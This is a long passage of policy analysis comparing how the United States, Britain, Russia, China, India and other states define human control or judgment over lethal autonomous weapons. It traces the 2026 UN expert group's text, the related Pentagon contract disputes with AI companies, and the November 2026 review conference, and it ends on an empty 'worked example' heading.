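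Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review, so whether a weapon needs one can depend on what counts as a "specific target group" that an operator may select. The directive gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example, and excludes a general class such as one model of tank. A missile that a commander aims at a particular platoon therefore needs no senior review, while a missile that looks for any tank of that model does. The definition sets no standard for how reliably the missile must recognise the right platoon.

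The 2023 text still exempts supervised weapons from senior review when they defend crewed bases and vessels against sudden or massed attacks. A separate exemption for supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels does not require the attack to be sudden or massed. Read literally, the text lets a supervised weapon defend a drone without senior review in more situations than it lets one defend a ship's crew.

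The directive would not help much with the officer who spends 20 seconds on each target, because it covers weapon systems and not software that only draws up target lists. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) also reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, so outsiders cannot learn what "appropriate" means from past decisions.

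### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. No revised text appears to be public.

The memorandum's main aim is to speed up the military's use of AI. It also requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed", although the same government finds the word "control" unhelpful in Geneva. A sailor watching a Phalanx has this kind of control, but the crew that launched a Harpy does not once the munition is searching alone. However, the memorandum applies the word to AI systems in general, and "as needed" does not specify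 when corrective action is required.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the department would reduce the risks of a revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, completed in June, would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. It would also require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill does not say what that judgment would look like. Such a law would stop the department from deleting the phrase, but not from interpreting it more loosely.

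The House committee's version would probably change more in practice. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would extend the directive to mission planning. The directive might then cover the hurried officer with a target list.

### The same words in a contract

In 2026 the wording also became a commercial matter when Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but that today's models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Unlike the objection based on human dignity, his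 would weaken as models become more reliable.

The Pentagon rejected the company's limits on 27 February. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took this as a clear sign that the department was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That may be right, but the decision is also consistent with the narrower position that the government, not a supplier, should set the rules. The department was not publicly known to be using Claude or any similar model in an autonomous weapon.

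OpenAI accepted the phrase that Anthropic had refused, "all lawful purposes", and negotiated some conditions. The main one is that its AI may not "independently direct autonomous weapons". This applies only where a law, a regulation or the defence department's own policy "requires human control". OpenAI quotes the condition in *Our agreement with the Department of War*, which uses the administration's name for the department.

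The 2023 directive requires human *judgment*. It mentions operator control over the choice of targets only when defining semi-autonomous weapons. Read literally, the directive may never require "human control" over an autonomous weapon, in which case this clause would add nothing to it. A court might read the clause more broadly, as covering any human role that policy demands, but the company's promise would still cover only what the department already required of itself.

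*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) discusses another difficulty, which is that the policy a contract refers to can change over time. The contract's testing requirement cites the directive of 25 January 2023, but its ban on directing autonomous weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date. If the revised directive requires less human involvement, the testing requirement might stay the same while the ban covers less.

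OpenAI says it can verify independently that the department respects the company's limits, partly by running software that monitors use. But it may not be able to do much about a breach, because the June memorandum tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval.

### Britain: involvement that may come beforehand

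*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean live supervision, or control through limits people set beforehand on how the weapon operates. The ministry warned that always insisting on live supervision could needlessly reduce performance, and gave the example of a ship defending itself against hypersonic missiles. A missile travelling at five times the speed of sound covers ten kilometres in about six seconds.

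The example is persuasive for missile defence, but the policy does not restrict control through preset limits to such cases. The ministry also says that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. That promise rules out little if setting limits can count as human involvement. Article 36 made the same objection in 2013, when the ministry still used the word "control".

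### Russia: control in whatever form a state chooses

In a 2019 working paper for the Geneva experts, Russia called human control an important limit on autonomous weapons. It said that an operator "or an upper-level control system" should be able to change what the weapon is doing or switch it off, but that each state should decide for itself what form the control takes.

The upper-level control system in the Russian wording need not be a person. One computer supervising another could qualify, though hardly anyone else would call that human control. Roff and Moyes also accepted intervention by another system, but only in addition to a human judgement about the attack.

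Russia has dismissed "meaningful human control" as having little to do with law and only politicising the talks. It also defines autonomous weapons narrowly, as uncrewed systems "other than ordnance" that carry out missions without any operator involvement. Since ordnance includes munitions, this definition probably excludes the Harpy, a loitering munition that most other definitions include.

### China: a ban on a weapon nobody wants

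In 2018 China surprised many delegations by supporting a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on their development. Its position paper that April gave such weapons five basic characteristics:

- **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no person intervenes or exercises control at any time during the task.
- **No termination:** nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
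- **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

China repeated the list in 2022, this time to describe "unacceptable" weapons. It called other weapons, even highly autonomous ones, "acceptable" if they always remain under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and they comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions.

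The definition of unacceptable weapons is narrow because a weapon apparently needs all five characteristics to meet it. Adding an off switch or freezing the software before launch would take a weapon out of the category. Existing law forbids indiscriminate weapons, so the ban would add almost nothing, and no commander would want a weapon that kills regardless of target and that nobody can stop.

China's description of acceptable weapons, in contrast, is quite strict, since it requires that humans be able to suspend them "at any time". A radar-hunting munition that nobody can recall after launch does not seem to meet this requirement. But it is not unacceptable either, because it attacks only radars and does not learn. Many of the weapons that governments disagree about fall into neither of China's two categories.

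### India and the states that want a treaty

India has put more effort into resisting a treaty than into defining the human role. In December 2023 it was one of four states to vote against a General Assembly resolution asking the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons. It has argued that a binding instrument would be premature, that the CCW is the proper forum, and that states should not stigmatise a technology. Its defence ministry's 2024 framework for trustworthy military AI lists reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy as principles, but not human control.

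India accepts human responsibility for decisions to use weapons. An Indian diplomat chaired the Geneva experts when they drew up most of their guiding principles, one of which is that people must remain responsible for these decisions because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. A government can endorse that principle without promising that anyone will examine a particular target.

Austria, Brazil and Chile went much further in 2018, when they proposed negotiating a binding treaty to ensure "meaningful human control over the critical functions" of lethal autonomous weapons. Those functions are selecting and attacking targets, so good design or careful planning alone would not meet the requirement. Pakistan had become the first state to call for a ban on such weapons in 2013.

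### Three kinds of disagreement

| Government | Its wording | What can satisfy it | New rule wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Judgment at whichever stage officials find appropriate | No |
| Britain | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Live supervision or limits set beforehand | No |
| Russia | Human control in a form each state chooses | A person or a higher-level system that can intervene | No |
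| China | Weapons "under human control" | The ability to suspend the weapon at any time | Yes, for a very narrow class |
| India | Human responsibility | Someone who answers for the decision | Not yet |
| Austria, Brazil and Chile | "Meaningful human control" | Control over selecting and attacking targets | Yes |

Governments disagree about whether human control is a new rule or a restatement of existing law. The simplest test is whether a government would reject a weapon whose every attack was lawful. The United States would have no reason to. States that want an independent requirement of human control might, because for them a lawful result does not show that a person made the decision. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists draft articles submitted by the United States, Britain and nine other states. Their title reflects the American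 position, describing prohibitions and other measures "on the basis of international humanitarian law".

Some wordings hide this disagreement. The Secretary-General's 2024 report, which Zamani summarises, listed the ability to exercise judgement "to the extent required by" humanitarian law as a necessary element of human control. Zamani asks whether humanitarian law here means only existing targeting rules or also new ones for autonomous weapons. A government that thinks existing law never requires a human to judge each target could accept this wording without changing anything it does.

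Governments differ on when people must exercise control. Britain accepts limits that people set before launch, whereas China considers a weapon acceptable only if people can suspend it at any point. According to Zamani, some states want human control at every stage, including design and development.

Zamani prefers to put most of the control early, through strict, regular weapons reviews and safeguards before deployment. He points out that the operator enters late in the process and can influence only what the design allows. Live control also depends on a working link. Russia's Uran-9 ground robot often lost its remote control in Syria, which would have left its operators without control when they needed it. These limits are a good reason to require early control as well, but they do not show that a designer's work can replace a judgement about a particular street, which nobody can make years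 in advance.

**A limit on the weapon or on its use.** The Chinese ban of 2018 covered use but not development, so an army could build and store the forbidden weapons and decide in a crisis whether to use them. The American review assesses a weapon together with its intended mission, surroundings and targets, and a substantial change in any of these requires a new review. This is more sensible than approving a weapon in general, but outsiders find a rule about use harder to check because they would need to know what the commander knew at the time.

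A government's position on one of the three disagreements does not determine its position on the others. A government could want a new treaty that regulates only use, or insist on live control but think existing law already requires it. Delegations that argue about "control" without separating these issues can easily spend a session addressing different questions.

### Is the dispute only about words?

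In December 2016, Roff gave the Geneva delegates a paper arguing that "appropriate human judgment" and "meaningful human control" can be reconciled because they are "essentially saying the same thing". She later restated her two main reasons in her essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law.

Roff's first reason is that the American military's Law of War Manual places the duties of distinction and proportionality on persons, not weapons. Her understanding of human control starts from the same point. Her second reason is that American doctrine already distinguishes *positive control*, the assurance that forces will carry out authorised orders, from *negative control*, the prevention of unauthorised use. Both concern who may authorise force and which tasks they may delegate. She thinks the debate over autonomous weapons is really about delegation too.

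Roff is right that neither term requires anyone to steer a weapon or pull a trigger, and that both put the duty on people. But she and Moyes had also asked for human judgement about each attack at the tactical level, which the directive does not require. Under the directive, if senior officials found it appropriate, a commander could authorise a weapon to attack tanks across a province for a week, which would fail Roff and Moyes's standard. Both terms concern human control, but they need not require the same amount of it. Roff herself complains that the standards for "meaningful" control have become "sliding goal posts".

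Stop Killer Robots' *Convergences in state positions on human control* argues that states require much the same things whether they say "meaningful", "sufficient" or "appropriate", particularly in three areas that could provide the technical basis for rules. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, likewise describes three policy wordings among Australia's allies as resting on "one legal substrate".

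The Secretary-General's 2024 report gives the convergence claim some support. According to Zamani, the elements that states named include:

- enough information about the weapon and the context to comply with the law;
- human judgement to the extent that humanitarian law requires;
- limits on tasks and types of target;
- limits on duration, area and scale of use;
- the ability to change the weapon's objectives;
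- the ability to interrupt or deactivate it.

Most of these measures also appear somewhere in the American, British, Russian or Chinese documents, so anyone drafting a treaty could start from a common list. But governments disagree about which measures are compulsory. The American directive calls for clear procedures to deactivate a weapon's functions, yet it also allows homing missiles that nobody can stop after launch. Britain lists live supervision as one option, while China seems to treat it as a condition of acceptability.

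Governments can therefore apply the same list and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose a crew launches a weapon against tanks in an empty desert, limits it to 20 minutes, and cannot recall it. Britain could accept the limits set before launch as enough human involvement, and American officials could approve the weapon after review. The weapon would fail China's condition for acceptable weapons, and a government that insists on all six elements would also reject it. Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty, so it has an interest in stressing how close states are, while governments that oppose a treaty have an interest in stressing the differences.

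### The case for vague words

Some of the vagueness is deliberate. According to Roff, Moyes said privately that meaningful human control was a "political concept" for getting states to discuss a ban. It worked quite well for that. Governments have discussed human control for more than a decade, and the phrase has become a common reference point even for governments that reject it.

Vague terms also remain useful for longer. If states had set a minimum decision time or a maximum search area in 2014, they would probably have based it on weapons that are now out of date. Crootof argues that states can work out what the terms require later.

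Someone still has to define what "meaningful" and "appropriate" require, but the process for doing so is weak. American reviewers make the most detailed decisions about autonomy and keep nearly all of them secret. In Geneva, one objection is enough to block a more precise text. Domestic courts can develop a vague standard such as "reasonable care" through published judgments that lawyers cite in later cases, but there is no similar process for "appropriate" human judgment.

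The use of the phrase can also shift without anyone noticing. Zamani points out that Article 36's 2013 paper first called on the British government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks, then used the phrase as a test for which weapons the government should not develop. A diplomat may agree to the phrase as a duty on commanders and later find that others treat it as a ban on a class of weapons. Zamani fears that without more clarity the phrase will provide neither ethical protection nor practical compliance.

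Vague terms do the most harm outside diplomacy, when people have to act on them. A delegation can accept a phrase that eleven governments interpret in eleven ways because nobody has to apply it immediately. An officer with a queue of targets has to apply it right away, and so do an AI company's staff when they must decide whether a customer has broken a contract.

Accepting a vague phrase was a reasonable way to start the talks, but the phrase is a poor standard for judging a weapon. Governments could improve it without agreeing on a definition. Each could publish how it would classify a dozen fictional weapons, such as a ship's gun left in automatic mode or a munition that nobody can call back after launch, and explain what would change its answers. This would reveal little about secret weapons and would quickly show where two governments that use the same words disagree.

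## Reading the 2026 United Nations text: one paragraph, several interpretations

Governments came closest to a common wording on 4 September 2026, when the GGE adopted by consensus a set of elements for a future instrument. The elements define lethal autonomous weapons and require "control and human judgment" over them. Three days earlier, delegations were still arguing about the order of those words. On the last afternoon, Turkey said it would join the consensus based on its own understanding of what the words meant.

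The fullest record of these debates is a set of transcripts on a UN website, which software produces from the recordings. The UN warns that they are not official records, and they contain mistakes. For example, in the transcript of a meeting the following week, the group's chair appears to describe the text as requiring "controlling human judgment". He almost certainly said "control and human judgment", because he refers to "such control and human judgment" a few words later.

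### From "context-appropriate" to "control and human judgment"

The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group from 2024 to 2026 and repeatedly revised a draft that delegates called the rolling text. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 version would have banned weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". Campaigners wanted "meaningful" instead of "context-appropriate". The chair's term was easier for governments to accept, but it did not specify who decides what suits the context.

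In den Bosch tried to find out what governments took the phrase to mean by putting three guiding questions to an informal consultation in May 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. One was whether humanitarian law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages its targets. Another was whether the phrase acknowledged that people can sometimes exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance beforehand. A government that thinks direct control is always necessary has to reject any weapon that nobody can contact after launch, while one that accepts indirect control can approve such a weapon if someone has set suitable limits.

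The drafts came quickly in 2026. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists five texts or sets of amendments between June and early September, before the final report. The draft of 7 July required "human judgement and control" in paragraph 36 and listed measures for achieving it. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the group, summarised the main ones:

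- oversight by a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess legal obligations and ethical considerations;
- limits on the scale of operation, the type of target, the time, the space and the number of engagements;
- assurances that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission parameters;
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

In August, In den Bosch suggested reversing the phrase to "control and human judgment". He also split the subject across four paragraphs, covering the applicable law, the need for control and judgment, the context, and the measures.

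Anyone comparing statements about "paragraph 36" has to check which draft the speaker was using. In July, paragraph 36 contained both the requirement and the measures. The August suggestions moved the measures to paragraph 38, and the draft of 3 September had them in paragraph 37. By the next afternoon, Turkey was citing 36(d) for the rule about mission parameters, so the measures were back in paragraph 36.

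The final text dropped parts of the July draft. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the result "significantly watered down" and blamed certain states, including Russia and the United States. It lists the reference to ethical considerations among the losses, but nothing else from the four measures above. It also lists all references to design and development, which Britain and others had treated as stages where people exercise control.

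### Which weapons the definition covers

The control provisions apply only to weapons that fit the definition in paragraph 25. The international lawyer Aurel Sari quotes the adopted wording in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The paragraph defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ..." that is "capable of" identifying a target, selecting it and attacking it with fatal results "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

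The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 differed in describing a "functionally integrated" combination, using "can" instead of "is capable of", and not mentioning loss of life. During the debate on this paragraph, one delegation thought the label "lethal" already covered loss of life, according to a United Nations transcript.

A few hours before the adoption, In den Bosch read out the understandings the group had worked from. According to the United Nations transcript, he said the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement. What a manufacturer designed a weapon to do does not matter, and neither does the weapon's primary function. The group had considered proposals based on these criteria but had not adopted them.

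In den Bosch also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category and the weapon selects which objects within it to attack, the weapon still fits the definition. No delegation disputed these understandings when he invited comments.

Applied to some familiar cases, the definition and the chair's understandings seem to lead to these results:

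| Weapon or system | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun in automatic mode with a sailor watching | Probably | It could kill an aircrew without anyone intervening, even though its main purpose is to stop missiles |
| Missile that looks for any tank of one model | Yes | People name a category and the missile picks the tank |
| Missile sent against a tank formation that a commander has identified | Apparently not | People have determined the group |
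| Interceptor that can only catch small drones in a net | Probably not | It is hard to see how it could cause loss of life |
| Software that recommends targets to an officer | Not by itself | The officer intervenes before any attack |

The distinction between a formation and a category closely resembles the one in the American directive. It exempts some weapons from the control provisions even though software finds the object they hit. In a missile sent against a particular platoon, the software could misidentify a nearby lorry as a tank. The ordinary law of targeting would still apply to the strike, but the listed measures, such as limits on time and area, would not.

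A test based on a weapon's primary function would have excluded far more weapons from the text. A navy could have argued that its guns exist to destroy missiles and that any deaths are incidental. The group rejected that test and so kept air defences within the text, including the weapons that have shot down airliners.

Sari objects that the definition may now be too wide. Under the older wording, a component counted only if it had a functional link to the weapon. A military weather station might send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station would not have been part of the weapon. "Operating together" is a much looser connection. In a network, one sensor may spot a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may classify it, and whichever launcher is nearest may fire. An hour later, a different sensor and launcher may do the same job. The machines that count as the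 weapon then change during the battle, and nobody can necessarily say in advance which ones they will be.

In den Bosch had told delegates that the new formula meant the same as the old one and avoided terms that they might understand differently. Sari doubts that the meaning is the same, because engineers normally integrate components on purpose, while machines can operate together in combinations that nobody designed. Read literally, the word "capable" extends the definition further, to sensors and software that could contribute to an autonomous attack. States might then have to conduct legal reviews of equipment that is not a weapon, and Sari thinks it unclear whether the group intended this.

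The wide definition is a bigger problem for reviewers than for commanders. Before an attack, a commander can decide which sensors and launchers may take part, and limit them, while a reviewer would have to consider every combination the network might form. But a commander who has not made that decision may restrict a launcher to one valley without knowing which sensors are selecting its targets. The definition is therefore useful for judging control only if someone specifies the combination first.

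### One adjective for two nouns

Israel explained most clearly why some governments wanted to reverse "human judgment and control". In the United Nations (2026) transcript of 1 September, its delegate argued that the older phrase, read as a single concept, suggested that people must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Israel thinks people can also exercise judgment by designing the system, setting its operating limits, planning the mission and deciding to activate it.

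Britain supported the change for a different reason. Armed forces control their people and equipment in many ways, and the British delegate called human mechanisms "only one facet" of the controls that the law may require. In Britain's view, people judge what an attack is likely to do, and "measures of control" put that judgment into effect. Some of these measures apply to the weapon and others to how people use it.

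Norway was "very skeptical" and regarded "human judgment and control" as already a major concession. It gave three reasons for keeping the emphasis on human control: people should keep a central role in the use of force, they have to interpret the law and apply it to the facts, and they must be able to act on the result by directing and limiting what the weapon does.

Pakistan objected that if the text puts "human" before "judgment" but not before "control", a reader may conclude that the control need not be human, and that a machine could control itself. Human Rights Watch also wanted "human" attached to both words. The wording matters because Russia's 2019 working paper had accepted an "upper-level control system" as an alternative to an operator.

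The August wording largely answered this point in its next sentence, where human beings exercise the control "directly or indirectly". Greece accepted the new order for that reason. Colombia also noted that the sentence made the control human, but wanted further changes. With such a sentence beside it, the reversed phrase does not let a computer replace people altogether, but a government can more easily argue that people's role is to judge and that machines can do most of the controlling.

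### Deciding beforehand or being able to act later

The same sentence of the August draft caused a more practical dispute. It allowed direct or indirect control by human beings "provided they determine", based on the attack's anticipated effects, that using the weapon will comply with humanitarian law. Governments on both sides disliked this condition.

Suppose a crew switches an air-defence battery to automatic mode at six in the evening, after confirming that the airspace is closed. At midnight the airspace reopens, and airliners begin to pass overhead.

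Norway feared that the August wording would treat the initial decision to attack as sufficient. It pointed to the duty of constant care for civilians in the 1977 treaty, which requires people to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Pakistan similarly argued that a state could satisfy the paragraph by deciding in good faith that a weapon would comply with the law, even if the state had no means of restraining the weapon afterwards.

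Israel thought the August wording was too demanding because it might require a human determination for every use. It proposed that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, provided that the use of LAWS "will comply" with humanitarian law. Under that version, the paragraph would not require anyone to make a decision about the battery. The crew would still have to take the precautions that existing law requires, but the text on human control would add nothing to them.

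Many delegations discussed an alternative from Ireland. It stated that the text did not imply constant direct control, but it required people to make the necessary judgments and "retain the capacity to give effect to" them throughout the weapon's operation. Norway wanted to add that this includes cases where changing circumstances require a new assessment. The battery's crew would then need some way to learn that the airspace had reopened and to switch the battery off or narrow its target profile.

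Singapore objected that the Irish wording seemed to demand constant control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible when missiles arrive within seconds. Norway replied that the wording requires only that, whenever the law calls for a judgment, people can apply the result to the weapon at that point. This is a good answer because nobody can assess each missile in the last few seconds, so the law cannot sensibly require it, but the battery's crew have plenty of time to respond to a change in air traffic.

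According to Pakistan, the United States proposed that people give effect to their judgments through direct or indirect control, including measures they take before using the weapon. Pakistan welcomed this but suspected that "giving effect" might mean only that personnel act with care and diligence. Its delegate argued that care "is a standard of conduct", while capacity is an ability to act. A diligent crew would still lack that capacity if the weapon had no off switch.

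The ICRC took a middle position. It told the group that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. A commander could meet this requirement even with a weapon that nobody can recall, by sending it into an area where it can do no unlawful harm. However, the ICRC shared New Zealand's concern that people must put compliance into action and not stop at a determination.

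### Requirements or examples

Governments also disagreed about whether they had to follow the listed measures. The ICRC held that all of them were required, although the details would vary from one attack to another. It argued that the measures were already so general that making them optional would leave the list meaningless. They set no maximum area or duration, and two of them said only that a user "can" limit or deactivate the weapon.

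Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations, since states need to respond to their particular circumstances. Israel called them practical tools and wanted the text to say that measures "can include, where appropriate" those on the list. It added that South Korea, the United States and several others also did not read the list as a set of requirements for every situation. Bangladesh complained that words such as "include inter alia" and "can limit" risked making essential safeguards optional.

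Norway's delegate called In den Bosch's introductory sentence to the list quite clever because it "neither states that the elements are mandatory nor that they are optional". Pakistan wanted mandatory language but was willing to accept this approach, on the grounds that if the group could not make the measures compulsory, it should at least not make them optional. Both governments knowingly accepted a sentence that Canada and the ICRC would read in opposite ways.

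The August version of the list dropped the limit on the number of engagements, apparently because "scale of operation" already covered it. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for it back. Norway explained that, with such a limit, a weapon would need some kind of renewed authorisation after a set number of strikes, which would keep its behaviour close to what the commander intended. An inspector can also check a number far more easily than a "scale". The ICRC also wanted the group to restore another limit from an earlier draft, one that confined these weapons to targets that are military by nature.

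Israel's proposal would have considerably narrowed the rule on mission parameters. Under the draft, a weapon could not modify its mission unless a human carried out or authorised the change. Israel suggested preventing only modifications that would violate humanitarian law, because a system may lawfully update itself within limits that people have set. If a weapon switched from attacking radars to attacking lorries without human authorisation, it would break the draft rule but not Israel's version, provided every lorry was a lawful target.

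### Which law the control has to serve

Control and judgment are supposed to ensure compliance with the law, so their scope depends partly on which law the text cites. Israel wanted the text to mention only humanitarian law because it feared that a broader reference would import duties from other bodies of law. Bangladesh and Panama wanted a wider reference that included human rights law, and Pakistan mentioned state responsibility. The United States proposed the "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict", which Norway understood to include human rights law as far as it applies in war.

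According to Human Rights Watch, the final text narrows the scope to humanitarian law alone, but In den Bosch's summary refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict". If his summary follows the adopted wording closely, Norway can still interpret the text as covering human rights law, which Israel can still dispute. The difference could matter in occupied territory, where troops may have to follow both the rules for combat and stricter rules for policing.

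### From "predictable" to "can be understood"

The July draft also required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In a working paper that August, the ICRC (2026) argued that this requirement, together with the draft's ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, puts into practice the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks. It also valued the measures in paragraph 36 as practical guidance on human judgement and control.

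Pakistan gave the fullest defence of the four words. In the United Nations (2026) transcript of 2 September, its delegate set out what each contributes:

1. People can judge the anticipated effects of a weapon only if they can anticipate its behaviour, which is predictability.
2. Their judgment is only meaningful if the weapon behaves that way consistently, which is reliability.
3. Investigators can establish who was accountable afterwards only if they can trace and explain what happened.

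Russia said that it did not understand what the concepts meant or how anyone would apply them. It offered to help define them but would not agree to mention them without a definition. At the same meeting, the United States said that several of the remaining paragraphs either misstated humanitarian law or went beyond the group's mandate. It considered the ban on unpredictable effects unclear and duplicative, though it could work with the ideas of anticipating and limiting effects.

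Russia's complaint had some substance. Britain did not oppose the concepts, but it pointed out in that afternoon's debate that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, its delegate was particularly concerned about "traceable", which diplomats might take to mean tracing an attack back to a responsible person, but which engineers generally use for reconstructing the data and decision logic behind an AI system's output. Britain therefore preferred to speak only of explainability.

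Australia, Singapore and Britain wanted to put "adequately" or "sufficiently" before the terms. That would have avoided demanding perfect prediction, but someone would again have had to decide how much was enough. Ukraine, then at war, had fewer doubts about requiring predictability and reliability. It thought any responsible user would want both, and called the requirement "ordinary common sense".

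In his draft of 3 September, In den Bosch tried to keep the four terms by explaining them further. He acknowledged that some delegations did not consider them agreed terms in humanitarian law or think that states interpreted them the same way. The final text left them out. By his account, it still requires that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of 3 September, he chose "can be understood" because actual understanding is difficult to ensure.

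The new wording keeps part of the idea, because nobody can understand the anticipated effects of a weapon that behaves unpredictably. Pakistan's argument about predictability therefore still applies without the word. Traceability is harder to recover from the new wording, because a commander could understand beforehand what a weapon was likely to do and investigators could still have no record of why it did something else. The phrase also sets a lower standard than requiring the user to understand the weapon, since it might be enough that an engineer could understand it.

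### Turkey's statement and the other readings

Turkey spoke on the last afternoon, after In den Bosch had read out his understandings of the definition. It asked for its statement to go into the record, and he agreed. Turkey understands the text as follows:

- The references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law.
- They do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use.
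- Paragraph 36(d) allows autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand, including for navigation and self-protection.
- Where the text says "must", it reflects duties that a state already has. Turkey is not a party to the 1977 treaty, so it does not accept that treaty's rules by this route.

Few delegations would have disputed the point about constant control, and Norway and Ireland had offered to write it into the text. Turkey's denial of any new standard matters more, because it leaves little reason to consult the text separately from existing law. Turkey's reading of 36(d) depends on how wide the authorised parameters are. If a commander authorises attacks on "radars in this valley", a human still determines the kind of target and the place. If the authorisation covers any military vehicle in a province, the weapon can change its plans any number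 of times without leaving its parameters.

Delegations had disagreed about the verbs all week. In den Bosch said that some rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing duties. He deleted one paragraph partly for this reason, and Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Turkey's statement shows that even "must" did not settle the disagreement.

Most of the positions in the table concern the drafts of early September, and Turkey's concerns the text on the last day:

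| Party | What the wording on control requires | Are the measures compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Nothing beyond existing law | Only as far as existing law requires |
| Israel | A lawful result, which people can secure beforehand | No |
| United States | Judgments that take effect through direct or indirect control, including prior measures | No, according to Israel |
| Canada | People decide what control the context needs, before or during the attack | No |
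| Norway | People judge, and can act on a new judgment if circumstances change | Deliberately left open |
| Pakistan | The same, and a decision beforehand cannot replace the ability to act | Preferably yes |
| ICRC | Users control the weapon's effects in each attack | Yes, with details that vary |

These readings would rarely lead to different verdicts on a weapon that a crew supervises throughout and can stop immediately. They differ when the weapon is out of contact and the situation changes. Israel could then point to the measures taken beforehand, while Norway would want to know who could have acted on the new information.

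During the week of the adoption, UNIDIR ran four workshops in which delegates discussed fictional attacks and the legal questions they raised. Such cases can show where the readings differ, but a government that commits to an answer gives up some of the freedom the vague wording leaves it.

### The review conference of November 2026

The group asked the treaty's review conference to endorse the elements and decide by consensus what to do next. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, but governments already disagreed about its purpose. Turkey had declared that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussions, while Austria warned that another mandate only to deliberate would resolve nothing.

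Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, reported that 42 states were ready to negotiate in September 2025. A year later, Human Rights Watch put the number at 76. Seventy of those states were among the convention's 128 parties, but under the convention's rules a majority cannot overrule an objection.

The proposals before the conference were fairly ambitious. A group of seven countries from different regions called for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested 15 negotiating days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. A protocol to the convention would bind the states that joined it. A research paper for the German parliament, *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler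 autonomer Waffensysteme* (Bundestag, 2026), judged on 6 November that a binding protocol was rather unlikely because of American and Russian opposition.

On 20 November the conference kept Schialer's end date but dropped the protocol. The experts will continue drafting what is called only an "instrument" until 2028. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the conference asked the experts to recommend whether it should be legally binding.

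Leaving the legal status of the result open will make the wording on human control harder to negotiate. A government might accept compulsory measures in a political declaration but oppose the same wording in a treaty. Delegates will have to bargain over words such as "must" and "can" without knowing what each concession will commit them to. The group also works by consensus, so Russia, the United States and Turkey could block any recommendation that the result be binding.

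## Worked example: one loitering munition judged by each benchmark

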